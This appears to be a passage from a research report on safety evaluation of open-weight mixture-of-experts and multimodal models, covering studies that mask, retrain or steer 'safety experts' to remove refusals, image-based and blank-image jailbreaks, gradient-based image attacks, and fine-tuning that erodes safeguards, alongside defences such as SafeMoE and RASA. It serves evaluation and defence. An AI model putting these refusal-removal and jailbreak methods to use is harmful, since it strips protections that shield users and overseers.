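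Moonshot's disclosures are also uneven. Its technical report includes a substantial test of hacking ability, in which K3 completed 14 of 36 exploit-writing tasks and GLM-5.2 completed 8. According to Neurohive, the company regards its cyber results as a lower bound and promises to repeat the assessment at each major update. But the Kimi K3 model card has no safety section. In a footnote about a coding benchmark that includes some security tasks, Moonshot lists how many of the 80 tasks triggered refusals or other safeguards in competing models (14 for Claude Fable 5, 10 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3 for GPT-5.5), but gives no such number for K3.

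Moonshot publishes less about how it trains this family of models than it did a year ago. It reported training K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, but K3's model card gives no token count. NVIDIA (2026) lists the size of K3's text and image training data, and how Moonshot collected and labelled it, as "Undisclosed". Without a token count, outsiders can't estimate K3's training compute even roughly, as they can for Llama 4 using Meta's figures.

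The most serious gap in what developers publish is the composition of the training data. Moonshot described how it collected its data but did not release the datasets. Qwen3.5's entry mentions trillions of tokens of text, images and video but names no datasets. Meta named its broad sources but did not give their proportions.

Without this information, evaluators can't rule out that a benchmark's questions were in the training set, which is one reason CAISI keeps some of its tests private. They also can't tell why a model answers a question poorly. If a model gives vague replies to questions about a dangerous pathogen, it may have learned the details in pre-training and then learned in post-training to withhold them, or the developer may have filtered the material out so that the model never learned it. The two cases look alike in a chat window, but the difference matters when the weights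 are open, because a user can train away the reluctance fairly easily but would have to find and supply the missing knowledge.

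## Studies of routing and refusal inside the models

Researchers who download a mixture-of-experts model can try to find which weights produce refusals. If refusal depends on a few experts, a small change to the weights could remove much of the protection. An outside auditor checking the model's safety would also know which parts to examine. If the whole model contributes to refusal, there is no small set of parts to change or examine.

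Work from 2025 reported short lists of this kind. Several papers from 2026 question what the lists mean, and some find that routing is much more closely related to the topic of the request than to refusal. Most of the experiments used text-only models with 7 to 47 billion parameters, far smaller than Kimi K3.

### How researchers look for safety experts

The search usually starts with counting. Researchers run a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through a model and record which experts the routers select. For an expert *e* and a set of prompts *D*, the selection frequency is

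$$f_e(D) = \frac{\text{number of tokens in } D \text{ for which the router selects } e}{\text{number of tokens recorded in } D}$$

Researchers subtract each expert's selection frequency on harmless requests from its selection frequency on harmful ones. If a router selects an expert for 30 per cent of the tokens in harmful requests and 5 per cent of those in harmless requests, the difference is 25 percentage points. Experts with large differences become candidates for the label "safety expert".

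*SAFEx* (2025), a study from Shenzhen University and ByteDance, used a variant with three sets of prompts: plain harmful requests, the same requests reworded as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals), and harmless requests. Frequencies depend on the prompts sampled, so the team repeated the count on several random samples and kept only the experts that ranked near the top every time. It then sorted these experts into two groups. The team presumed that experts ranking high on both plain and jailbreak requests recognise harmful content, and that those ranking high only on the plain requests, which the models usually refused, control refusal.

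The team tested the first group by training simple classifiers on each expert's output. These classifiers distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones better than classifiers trained on the outputs of randomly chosen nearby experts. To test the second group, the team masked the experts so that the routers could not select them, then measured how often the model still refused plain harmful requests.

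| Model | Experts masked | Share of routed experts | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 6,144 | 0.2% | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 5 of 1,440 | 0.3% | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 of 1,728 | 0.3% | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 256 | 0.8% | 70.8% | 51.2% |

A drop of about 20 points in refusals is large for masking so few experts, although every model still refused more than half of the requests. The main weakness is that the masking results include no comparison with randomly chosen experts. The closest is a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B in which the team skipped the repeated sampling and got a set of 15 experts. Masking those lowered refusals by only 7 points, so the choice of experts seems to matter.

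It is less clear that these experts have a special role in safety. *SAFEx* found that harmless requests activated experts in much the same pattern as plain harmful ones. It identified the refusal group by comparison with jailbreaks, not with harmless requests, so the group could include experts that do general work. *RASET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the masking on five models and found that average accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 69.9 to 45.4 per cent. The masked models gave answers that a classifier judged harmful to 28.9 per cent of harmful requests, but only 6.6 per cent of requests received a harmful answer that was also coherent and on topic. Some refusals may have been lost because masking damaged the models' general abilities.

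*SAFEx* also reports that mixture-of-experts models are easier to jailbreak than dense ones. The refusal rate of Qwen3-30B-A3B fell by 48.4 points on the reworded requests, compared with 27.8 for the dense Qwen3-32B. But the dense model uses about ten times as many parameters for each token, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of routing.

### Routing follows topic more closely than refusal

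Harmful and harmless requests usually differ in subject as well as in intent. If the harmful requests are mostly about explosives and the harmless ones are mostly about recipes, an expert that handles chemistry will look like a safety expert. Zhang and colleagues ran three probes to separate the effects of subject and intent.

In the first, they gave a model the same harmful request twice, followed once by a prewritten refusal and once by a prewritten compliant answer, and recorded the routing as the model processed each answer. As a control, they compared refusals of different requests. For each pair of runs, they measured how many of the top eight experts in each layer the two runs shared, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their routing probabilities, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and rises as they differ.

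| Model | Same request, refusal and compliance: shared experts (of 8) | Divergence | Different requests, both refused: shared experts (of 8) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.92 | 0.043 | 5.34 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.18 | 0.014 | 6.71 | 0.349 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 | 0.005 | 5.79 | 0.031 |

In gpt-oss-20b, switching from refusal to compliance changed almost none of the eight leading experts, while switching to another request changed between two and three of them. The result for Qwen3 is less clear-cut, because the routing divergence differs greatly between the two conditions but the number of shared experts differs by only about half an expert.

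In the second probe, the researchers put a fixed passage before harmless coding and translation tasks to induce a refusal. This barely changed the routing. The divergence was 0.010 for coding and 0.035 for translation, and more than seven of the eight leading experts stayed the same. When the researchers kept the passage but changed the task from coding to translation, the divergence rose to 0.338 and the two runs shared only 2.93 of the eight leading experts.

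For the third probe, they rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones on a similar topic. For example, a request for a plan to hack into a government database became one for a plan to protect it. The divergence between a request and its rewrite was 0.101, compared with 0.236 for random pairs of harmful requests and 0.228 for random pairs of harmless ones. Changing the intent had somewhat less than half the effect of changing the whole request. This may overstate the influence of intent, because some rewrites also changed the subject, such as one that turned a question about breaking into a marriage into one about courtship.

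*RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figures, but the two papers share authors and data, so *RARE* is not an independent replication. It also reports that harmful requests had a divergence of 0.522 from coding tasks and 0.707 from translation tasks, both larger than the 0.415 between coding and translation. Anyone who compares harmful requests with unrelated harmless ones will therefore find large differences in routing, even if the routers don't respond to harmfulness as such.

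The probes have limits. The researchers list seven matched pairs for the third probe and give no prompt counts in describing the other two. In the second probe, they recorded routing only on the words of the original task, so the result doesn't show what the routers do while a model writes its refusal. *RARE* says the results "do not exclude behavior-associated experts".

### Counting every selected expert

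What researchers count also affects how concentrated refusal appears. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, compared routing on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in three models: gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE, a small open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They looked at the last five tokens of each prompt and at first counted only the highest-scoring expert for each token. On this count, a few experts stood out in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, as the safety-expert view predicts. In Mixtral, the routing differences were spread more widely even on this first count.

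But these models run several experts on each token: four in gpt-oss-20b, eight in OLMoE and two in Mixtral. When Marbut and colleagues counted all the experts run on each token, much of the concentration disappeared in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. They measured this with entropy, which is higher when the differences are spread over more experts. Averaged over three system-prompt settings, entropy rose by 38 per cent in gpt-oss-20b and, by the same calculation, by 44 per cent in OLMoE, but it hardly changed in Mixtral.

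Counting four or eight experts per token instead of one would tend to spread the differences anyway, so the rise in entropy is not strong evidence by itself. The routing probabilities in gpt-oss-20b are stronger evidence. Its four selected experts hold about 15 per cent of the total probability, while an even router would give any four of the 32 experts 12.5 per cent. The first-ranked expert has only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. Counting only the first-ranked expert therefore leaves out three others that contribute almost as much.

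The researchers also tested how well routing differences predict an expert's effect on behaviour. They used steering, which shifts a model's internal vectors along a direction associated with refusal, and measured how many of 100 harmful requests the model then answered. When they steered with a whole layer's output, the models answered between 66 and 94 per cent of requests, depending on the model and system prompt. A direction taken from a single expert achieved 78 per cent of that effect on average when the researchers could search across layers, and 54 per cent when they were limited to the layer used by the whole-layer method.

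One expert's output can therefore contain much of the information needed to change refusal, but a good deal of that information lies elsewhere. The share outside the experts seems to grow when an operator adds safety instructions at the start of a conversation. At the fixed layer, expert-level steering recovered 76 per cent of the whole-layer effect without such instructions and less than half with them. Marbut and colleagues suggest that the attention blocks, which carry information from the instructions to later tokens, account for the difference, but they did not test attention separately.

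The comparison between candidate safety experts and random ones is the most direct test of the routing method. In gpt-oss-20b, directions from the candidates worked on 32 per cent of requests on average, compared with 12 per cent for random experts, and the candidates kept a statistically significant lead under both safety prompts. They had no reliable advantage in the other two models. Without a system prompt, the candidates' directions worked on 27 per cent of requests in OLMoE, compared with 28 per cent for random experts, and on 25 per cent in Mixtral, compared with 23 per cent. In Mixtral, the random experts did better than the candidates once the researchers added a safety prompt.

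gpt-oss-20b is therefore an exception in one respect: its routing differences help to find experts that matter for steering. Its apparent concentration still faded when the researchers counted every selected expert. The steering comparison used only 25 harmful requests and very short answers, and GPT-4o, which judged the answers, agreed with human raters about 85 per cent of the time in a separate check. Small differences in these figures mean little.

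### How an expert can matter without being selected for safety

These findings are compatible because an expert can contribute to refusals even if the router selects it by topic. Suppose a router sends most chemistry questions to the same expert, including one about fertiliser and one about a bomb. If that expert performs part of the computation that leads the model to refuse the bomb question, masking it would make refusals less frequent.

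Zhang and colleagues have evidence for both halves of this explanation. Their probes suggest that routing mostly follows topic, but a few experts had a large effect on refusal. They retrained five experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite that harmful requests used more than harmless ones did. The model then gave coherent harmful answers to 61.5 per cent of test requests, compared with 8.2 per cent when they retrained five random experts and 68.5 per cent when they retrained all of them. The model with five random experts retrained also lost more general knowledge, which may explain part of its lower rate.

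The steering experiments in *RARE* also show that a model can stop refusing while its tokens go to much the same experts as before. The researchers shifted the internal vectors of six models in a direction that favours compliance. On average, the models complied with 14.6 per cent of harmful requests when routing was free to change, and 53.3 per cent when the researchers kept it close to its original path.

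### Defences based on routing

If refusal depends on sending harmful requests to the right experts, keeping those routes in place during fine-tuning should protect it. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, built a method called SafeMoE on this idea. For a harmful request, they define routing drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the routing probabilities before fine-tuning, *p*, and after it, *q*:

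$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The drift is 0 if fine-tuning leaves a router's probabilities unchanged, and about 0.08 if it moves the probabilities for two experts from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5 each.

Kim and colleagues first measured drift in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They fine-tuned each model separately on 5,500 ordinary instructions and on 5,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples. Drift increased during training and correlated strongly with the share of harmful answers. Even the ordinary data caused drift, but the harmful mixture caused more and made the models much less safe.

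SafeMoE interrupts fine-tuning at intervals to reduce the drift on a set of 100 harmful instructions. Fine-tuning on the dialogue mixture raised OLMoE's rate of unsafe answers from 0 to 62 per cent, and SafeMoE held it to 5 per cent. In a harsher test with 500 purely harmful examples, the rate for Llama 4 Scout was 7 per cent before fine-tuning, 79 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 3 per cent with SafeMoE. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 2, 84 and 7 per cent. SafeMoE did worst with OLMoE on a database-query task, where 17 per cent of answers remained unsafe. It added about 2 per cent to training time.

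A company that sells fine-tuning can build SafeMoE into its service, but anyone who trains downloaded weights can leave it out. Keeping the routing stable is also a limited defence, because retraining can change the experts themselves. When Zhang and colleagues retrained a few experts with SafeMoE in place, harmful requests still went to the same experts as before, but the attack's average success rate across three models fell only from 61.2 to 46.2 per cent.

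Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, identify a related problem in safety training. They gave OLMoE conventional safety training, which updates all the weights, until it responded harmlessly to at least 99 per cent of jailbreak prompts. When they made the trained model process the same prompts with the original model's routing, the share of harmless responses fell to between 54 and 61 per cent, depending on the type of jailbreak. Much of the improvement had come from sending the prompts to different experts. Although routing may follow topic in released models, training can evidently make safety depend on routing as well.

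Their own method, RASA, tries to avoid this by training the experts and the router in turn. It first selects experts that are more active on successful jailbreaks than on plain versions of the same requests, which the model refuses. It trains those experts to refuse while the router stays fixed, then trains the router to route jailbreak prompts more like the plain versions. After RASA, restoring the original routing lowered OLMoE's share of harmless responses by only 4 to 6 percentage points.

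Liang and colleagues call the selected experts "safety-critical", but their criterion is almost the reverse of that in *SAFEx*, which looked for experts that rank high on plain harmful requests but not on jailbreaks. The two methods could label quite different experts in the same model, so a list of safety experts is hard to interpret without knowing how they were selected.

Training with RASA against three types of jailbreak at once raised the share of harmless responses from 10–47 per cent to 98–100 per cent in OLMoE, and from below 10 per cent to 100 per cent in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The tests used new requests but the same types of jailbreak. Protection against types not used in training was uneven. A Qwen3 model trained only on persuasion-based jailbreaks gave harmful answers to every prompt of one other type. When an automated attacker could adapt over several turns of conversation, the share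 of harmless responses was only 45 to 55 per cent, even with an extended version of RASA.

RASA also made the models refuse more harmless requests that sound sensitive. After training on all three jailbreak types, the refusal rate for such requests rose from 17 to 24 per cent in OLMoE and from 5 to 24 per cent in Qwen3. After conventional safety training, the rate was 50 to 97 per cent.

To check that RASA had trained the right experts, the researchers undid its changes in the selected experts of OLMoE. The harmless share fell from 100 to 31 per cent. Undoing changes in the same number of random experts left it at 92 per cent. This control is weaker than it looks, because RASA had trained only the selected experts, so a random set would consist mostly of experts with no changes to undo. The result shows that RASA's effect depends on the experts it trained, but not where the original model's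 refusals came from.

The two defences also focus on different layers of OLMoE, which has 16. Between 86 and 96 per cent of RASA's selections were in the first four layers. Kim and colleagues found the most routing drift in the upper layers, and applying SafeMoE only to the top half protected the model about as well as applying it to all the layers.

### What an auditor can conclude

An auditor with the weights can measure how much a particular set of experts contributes to refusal in a particular version of a model. To interpret the result, the auditor also needs to run the same test on an equal number of random experts, since almost any experts might have the same effect. The auditor also needs to check that the altered model still works normally, since a broken model could be mistaken for one that has lost its refusals.

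Routing records alone are much weaker evidence. A change in routing after fine-tuning is a reason to test the model again, but harmless training also changes routing. Unchanged routing on ordinary tasks is little evidence that the model is still safe. After Zhang and colleagues retrained experts in a model to comply with harmful requests, the altered model still shared more than seven of its eight leading experts with the original on coding and translation. On harmful requests it shared an average of 5.66, so an auditor would have to include such requests to notice much difference.

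A model without obvious safety experts isn't necessarily harder to alter. Mixtral had the most diffuse routing of the three models that Marbut and colleagues studied, and whole-layer steering still made it answer between 77 and 92 per cent of harmful requests.

None of this work establishes how refusal is organised in the largest models, such as Kimi K3. Llama 4 Scout is the only model in these experiments that accepts images, and the researchers tested its refusals with text. The experts that matter for refusing written requests may differ from those that matter when the harmful part of a request is in an image, because image tokens can go to some experts more often than text tokens do, as in ARIA.

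## Safety tests with images, audio and video

A model that refuses a typed request may answer when the same request arrives as a picture, a chart, a recording or a mixture of these. Researchers have proposed three main explanations, and each implies a different remedy.

### Why the form of a request can matter

Developers may teach refusal mostly with text, which would leave a model reacting to certain words but much less to a photograph of the same thing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, found evidence of this in ten open-weight models. They searched each model for neurons (single values inside the network) that push it towards refusing. They found between 48 and 130 per model using harmful text, but at most nine using harmful images. Disabling the text neurons lowered refusals of typed harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average,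 and lowered refusals by about 20 points when the harm was only in a picture. Refusing harmful pictures therefore seems to depend partly on what the model learned from text.

Another possibility is that image tokens occupy a different region of the model's internal space. If a model learned to refuse from text, the vectors for a harmful picture may lie too far from those for harmful text to trigger a refusal. *MMAligner* (2026) describes a method of correcting these vectors that achieved an average refusal rate of 98.5 per cent on three types of multimodal jailbreak, compared with 67 to 81 per cent for four other methods that also work on internal vectors. This result doesn't prove that the mismatch caused the original failures.

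The separation between images and text is also incomplete. In *Seeing but Not Thinking*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B a picture of a digit followed by typed arithmetic, such as "+ 2 =". They subtracted the text vector for that digit from the image tokens and added the text vector for a different digit. When they did this in layers 8 to 42, the model gave the answer for the new digit more than 90 per cent of the time. The middle layers therefore represent pictures and words in much the same way, at least for simple concepts.

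Some requests are harmful only when the text and image are combined. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) pairs the question "Should I jump in front of this?" with a picture of a train. Every open model tested responded appropriately when the question named the train in words. With the picture, the same models gave safe but useless replies. Across the benchmark, adding images hardly changed how often the open models gave unsafe answers, but it made their answers less helpful.

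One possible remedy is to replace the image with a written caption, so that the model can use what it learned from text. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) tested this on 400 examples of everyday risks. Captions didn't help two of the three models and improved the third by less than 5 per cent, because the captions often left out the small visual detail that made the situation dangerous.

### Harmful text, harmful images and harmful combinations

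*Reading, Not Manipulating* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) has the most relevant results for mixture-of-experts models. It tests Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and Kimi-VL, a small relative of Kimi K3. Both tested models have about 3 billion active parameters. The main benchmark, HoliSafe, has separate safety labels for the text, the image and the two combined.

| Where the harm lies | Qwen3-VL: not refused | Kimi-VL: not refused |
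|---|---|---|
| Text only | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| Text and image | 15.0% | 72.0% |
| Image only | 84.5% | 93.0% |
| Only in the combination | 50.5% | 97.0% |

Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL both refused just 3 per cent of requests that were safe in every respect. Qwen3-VL refused most requests with harmful text, and adding a harmful image made no difference. It rarely refused when the text was harmless and the image was harmful. This pattern fits the idea that refusal training relied on text. Kimi-VL refused so few requests that its results provide less evidence about the cause.

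The image-only rates probably overstate the danger. Yang and colleagues graded answers by searching for standard refusal phrases, so a harmless description of a violent picture would count as a failure. The categories also contain different requests, which may not be equally easy to refuse. The paper reports 1,000 test requests per category, but nearly all its rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that each rate is based on 200 requests.

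Li, Zhang and colleagues presented each of 472 harmful intents to ten models in several ways, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the models refused. In one condition, they typed the request with no image. In two others, they typed a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity shown, and put the harmful content in the image as either writing or a picture. The table gives refusal rates for five of the ten models and the average for all ten.

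| Model | Typed request | Written in the image | Shown as a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 95.1% | 89.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 89.2% | 57.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 61.7% | 10.4% |
| Average of all ten | 92.6% | 87.5% | 65.3% |

Moving the words into an image lowered refusals by only about 5 points on average, while replacing them with a picture lowered refusals much more. Writing in an image also reaches the model as image tokens, so the position of those tokens in the model's internal space can't fully explain the larger drop. Words seem to trigger refusal fairly well once the model has read them. However, a picture can be more ambiguous than a sentence, and GPT-4o checked only whether the model refused, so some of the answers may have been harmless.

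Some other models are more vulnerable to harmful requests written in images. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) compared typed requests with the same kind of request written in an image, using 100 samples from FigStep, a benchmark of harmful instructions rendered as pictures of text. With safety guidance in the prompts, the attack success rate was higher for images than for typed requests in all three models, rising from 0 to 51.5 per cent in LLaVA-CoT, from 25.3 to 39.2 per cent in R1-OneVision and from 2 to 21 per cent in MiMo-VL-7B-RL. *Text2VLM* (2025), which converts text benchmarks into a mixture of text and images, also reports that LLaVA and VILA models refused the converted versions less often, especially for medical requests. Those models already failed to refuse many of the text originals.

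In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), by contrast, attacks succeeded more often when the text carried the harmful intent (47.2 per cent) than when the image did (32.3 per cent). This may be because models follow explicit instructions more easily than hints in a picture. An image can therefore weaken a model's refusals but also make the model less likely to work out what the user wants. Which effect is larger depends on the model and the requests.

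### The effect of an empty image

Adding a blank image to a request can change whether a model refuses it. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white picture to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. They tested 17 open-weight models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for 22 settings in total. An open model, Gemma-4-31B, judged the answers, and a second judge model agreed with it on about 95 per cent of them.

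The researchers measured each model's refusal threshold with a formula from signal detection theory:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(z(H) + z(F)\bigr)$$

*H* is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and *F* is the share of harmless requests it refuses. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A lower *c* means the model refuses more readily.

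With text alone, Kimi-VL's instruction-tuned version refused 72.5 per cent of the harmful requests and 8.6 per cent of the harmless ones, which gives a refusal threshold of 0.38. With the blank image, it refused 86.1 per cent of the harmful requests and 28.6 per cent of the harmless ones, and the threshold fell by 0.64 to −0.26. The lower threshold means the model refused more readily, but most of the extra refusals were of harmless requests.

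The blank image clearly shifted the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. With reasoning off, MiMo-VL-7B-RL's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 93.9 per cent to 69.6 per cent. Ordinary photographs usually had a similar effect, but adding text of the same length mostly did not.

In these experiments, the image seems to affect the final decision to refuse more than how the model processes the request. In most settings the image came after the request, so it couldn't change how the model processed the request itself, yet refusals still changed. When the researchers stopped later tokens from drawing on the image tokens, the change in refusals disappeared or shrank in four of five models.

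Li, Zhang and colleagues concluded that refusal depends mainly on the text, which Zhang, Feng and colleagues say is incorrect. The two teams' data conflict less than their conclusions do. Both found that adding a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals of harmful requests from about 97 to 98.5 per cent. Zhang, Feng and colleagues also found that it raised refusals of harmless requests that sound risky from 50.3 to 77.6 per cent. Li, Zhang and colleagues had used harmful requests that models almost always refuse, along with plainly harmless ones, so their tests could detect little change in the model's threshold for refusing. Evaluators need borderline requests to detect such a change.

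### Early fusion and attached encoders

Tests of ten models by Li, Zhang and colleagues give little evidence that the problem comes from attaching a vision encoder to a finished language model. If it did, models trained on text and images together should refuse harmful pictures more reliably. Four of the ten were natively multimodal, according to their developers, and six had attached encoders. Given a neutral instruction and a harmful picture, the native models refused 61 per cent of the time on average and the others 68 per cent. These averages mean little because the native models ranged from 10 to 93 per cent, but the groups were also similar in that text neurons dominated refusal in both.

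*FusionAudit* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 open-weight models by how deeply they combine vision and language. The researchers asked 1,500 questions about charts, documents and other images, then altered the images to see whether correct answers became wrong. In models with attached encoders, 97.0 per cent of correct answers became wrong under at least one of the strengthened alterations, compared with 88.4 per cent in models with shallow fusion and 75.6 per cent in those with deep or early fusion. The models also differ in age, size and training data, so the researchers treat the trend as a correlation. They measured wrong answers, which may not predict how a model handles a harmful request.

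The two papers also classify models differently. *FusionAudit* classifies Qwen3-VL as deep fusion because the model feeds visual information into several layers, but Li, Zhang and colleagues place it among the models with attached encoders. A cleaner test would train both designs on the same data, as Shukor and colleagues did to compare prediction error, then give both the same safety training and measure refusals.

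### How image tokens are routed

Shukor and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion active parameters and eight experts per layer, and found the same division between image and text experts as in ARIA. The division was strongest in the early layers, weaker in the middle layers and stronger again in the last layers.

Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. Experts that responded strongly to images were concentrated in the first and last layers, while those used for mathematics were mostly in the middle. The model solved 92.8 per cent of a set of mathematics problems as text, but between 87.4 and 89.0 per cent when it received them as clear images. When it got an image version wrong, it had usually read the image correctly but made a mistake in its reasoning. In the middle layers, routing differed more from the text version for the image versions with lower scores.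 Increasing the router scores of the mathematics experts improved results by up to 3.17 per cent on image-based tasks. Images might similarly bypass experts that contribute to refusals, but these experiments didn't test that.

Some designs reserve part of the model for one type of input. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open mixture-of-experts model with adapters, small extra sets of weights that are active only for image tokens. The routers had learned mainly from text, and the team wanted to add capacity for images without having to train new experts. *Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) goes further, describing a model that started with separate experts trained on audio, images and text, plus small shared experts for all three. Both teams evaluated their models on capabilities such as recognising text or understanding speech.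 If a developer trains such a model to refuse requests using only text, the image adapters or audio experts might remain almost unchanged, so these designs are good candidates for safety tests.

Yang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence linking image routing to safety. They first tried raising the router scores of experts associated with refusal. Even at the stronger setting, this lowered Qwen3-VL's average failure rate on harmful requests only from 41 to 39 per cent. They then left the routing unchanged and trained a simple classifier on the router scores at the last token of the prompt. The system refused any request the classifier labelled unsafe, which cut the average failure rate to about 4 per cent.

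The classifier had learned less about harm in general than this result suggests. When the researchers left image-only harm out of its training data, the failure rate for those requests rose from 14.5 to 83.4 per cent, almost as high as with no classifier. A similar classifier that used the model's ordinary internal vectors worked nearly as well, so the information these classifiers use isn't specific to routing. The router classifier stopped every harmful request on two other benchmarks, but those included no harmless requests to test for mistaken refusals. Adding the classifier lowered Kimi-VL's score on a general test of image understanding from 43 to 37 per cent, probably because the classifier blocked some ordinary questions.

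### What access to the weights adds

Anyone with the weights can compute gradients, which measure how much a small change in each part of the input would change the output. Gradients are especially useful with images because a pixel's brightness can change by a tiny amount, while a word can only be swapped for another word. An evaluator can therefore use gradients to search for a barely visible change that makes a model give a wrong or unsafe answer. Someone testing a hosted model would usually have to send many slightly different images and compare the replies.

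Attackers who download the model can run the same search, and the altered images they find sometimes work on other models too.

Passing one gradient-based test isn't strong evidence of safety. *FusionAudit* first used two standard methods of altering pixels, then a third designed around weaknesses seen in earlier results. In the models with deep or early fusion, the third method overturned 24.6 per cent of the correct answers after both standard methods had failed on them. The results give a minimum for how often a model can fail, because a better search could find more failures.

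### Gaps in coverage

*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reported that most public safety benchmarks and testing tools still focused on text. Multimodal benchmarks have multiplied since then. *SafeRI* (2026) uses five safety benchmarks, including one with 1,960 image-question pairs, half with safe scenes and half with unsafe ones, so testers can measure excessive refusal as well as harmful answers. But the main government evaluations of open-weight models test text and tool use, so they can't show whether adding an image would change the result.

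Deployers can also filter images with Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier that Meta made from Llama 4 Scout. According to *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta removed the routers and routed experts, kept the shared expert in each layer, and then trained the resulting model on safety labels. About three-quarters of the added training examples contained only text.

In Meta's internal tests of model answers, the Llama Guard 4 classifier caught 69 per cent of unsafe answers in English text conversations, but only 41 per cent when the prompt contained one image and 61 per cent when it contained several. It wrongly flagged between 9 and 11 per cent of safe answers. The classifier protects users only if a deployer installs it and sends the images through it.

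Audio and video need their own safety tests. None of the refusal comparisons described above used audio or video, although Kimi K3 accepts video and MiMo-V2.5 accepts both.

Testing a model with a written transcript also doesn't fully replace testing it with the recording. Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni turns each 30 seconds of sound into 200 tokens that carry tone and emotion as well as words. A model could therefore refuse a request in a transcript but answer the same request in a recording, or the reverse. Video adds the order of events, so a sequence of frames could show how to do something dangerous even if each frame looked harmless on its own.

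## Experiments on modifying released weights

Anyone who downloads a model can change it, so testing the original weights covers only one of the versions people may use. Researchers have studied four kinds of change. Ordinary fine-tuning, for example on mathematics problems, can accidentally weaken refusals. Narrow training on one kind of bad example, such as insecure code, sometimes makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Refusal removal deliberately stops the model from refusing requests while trying to keep its skills intact. The fourth kind is training a model towards a harmful skill that the released version lacks or has only in part.

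### Ordinary fine-tuning

Early experiments on how fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safety used general instruction data with no harmful content. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave more harmful answers after this training. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI, so the problem isn't limited to open-weight models.

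In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared four dense models with four mixture-of-experts models from the same families. They fine-tuned each model on GSM8k, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems with worked solutions, then gave it harmful requests. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and those scoring 3 or more counted as harmful. They also trained the models on solutions rewritten to contain careless reasoning, such as seeking quick confirmation of a first guess. The table shows the change in the share of harmful answers, in percentage points.

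| Family | Dense, ordinary solutions | Mixture-of-experts, ordinary solutions | Dense, careless solutions | Mixture-of-experts, careless solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4B; 30B-A3B) | +8.70 | −0.05 | +22.17 | +21.07 |
| Phi-3.5 (Mini; MoE) | +5.75 | +0.67 | +21.27 | +5.73 |
| Mistral (7B; Mixtral 8x7B) | +11.28 | +14.18 | +7.66 | +36.00 |
| OLMo (OLMo2-1B; OLMoE) | +0.29 | −0.42 | +0.29 | +4.63 |

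With ordinary solutions, the average rise was 6.5 points for the dense models and 3.6 for the mixture-of-experts models. Yan and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models are less vulnerable, but the evidence is thin. Although three of the four mixture-of-experts models barely changed, Mixtral worsened more than any dense model. With careless solutions, the mixture-of-experts models had the larger average rise.

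A control experiment kept the text of the problems but trained the models only to copy information from it. The share of harmful answers hardly changed, so learning to reason in a certain way seems to matter more than exposure to mathematical text. Even without further training, switching on Qwen3-4B's step-by-step reasoning raised its share of harmful answers from 15.4 to 22.9 per cent. That increase is nearly as large as the effect of fine-tuning the model on GSM8k, so tests before and after fine-tuning have to use the same reasoning setting.

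Reasoning data doesn't always have this effect. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) used a stricter criterion, which required safety to fall while reasoning scores held steady or improved. Only two of the models tested met it, both small dense Qwen2.5 models. A developer who fine-tunes a model for honest purposes therefore can't know whether its refusals have survived without testing them again. The same applies to models that take audio input, since *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless training data weakened their safety too.

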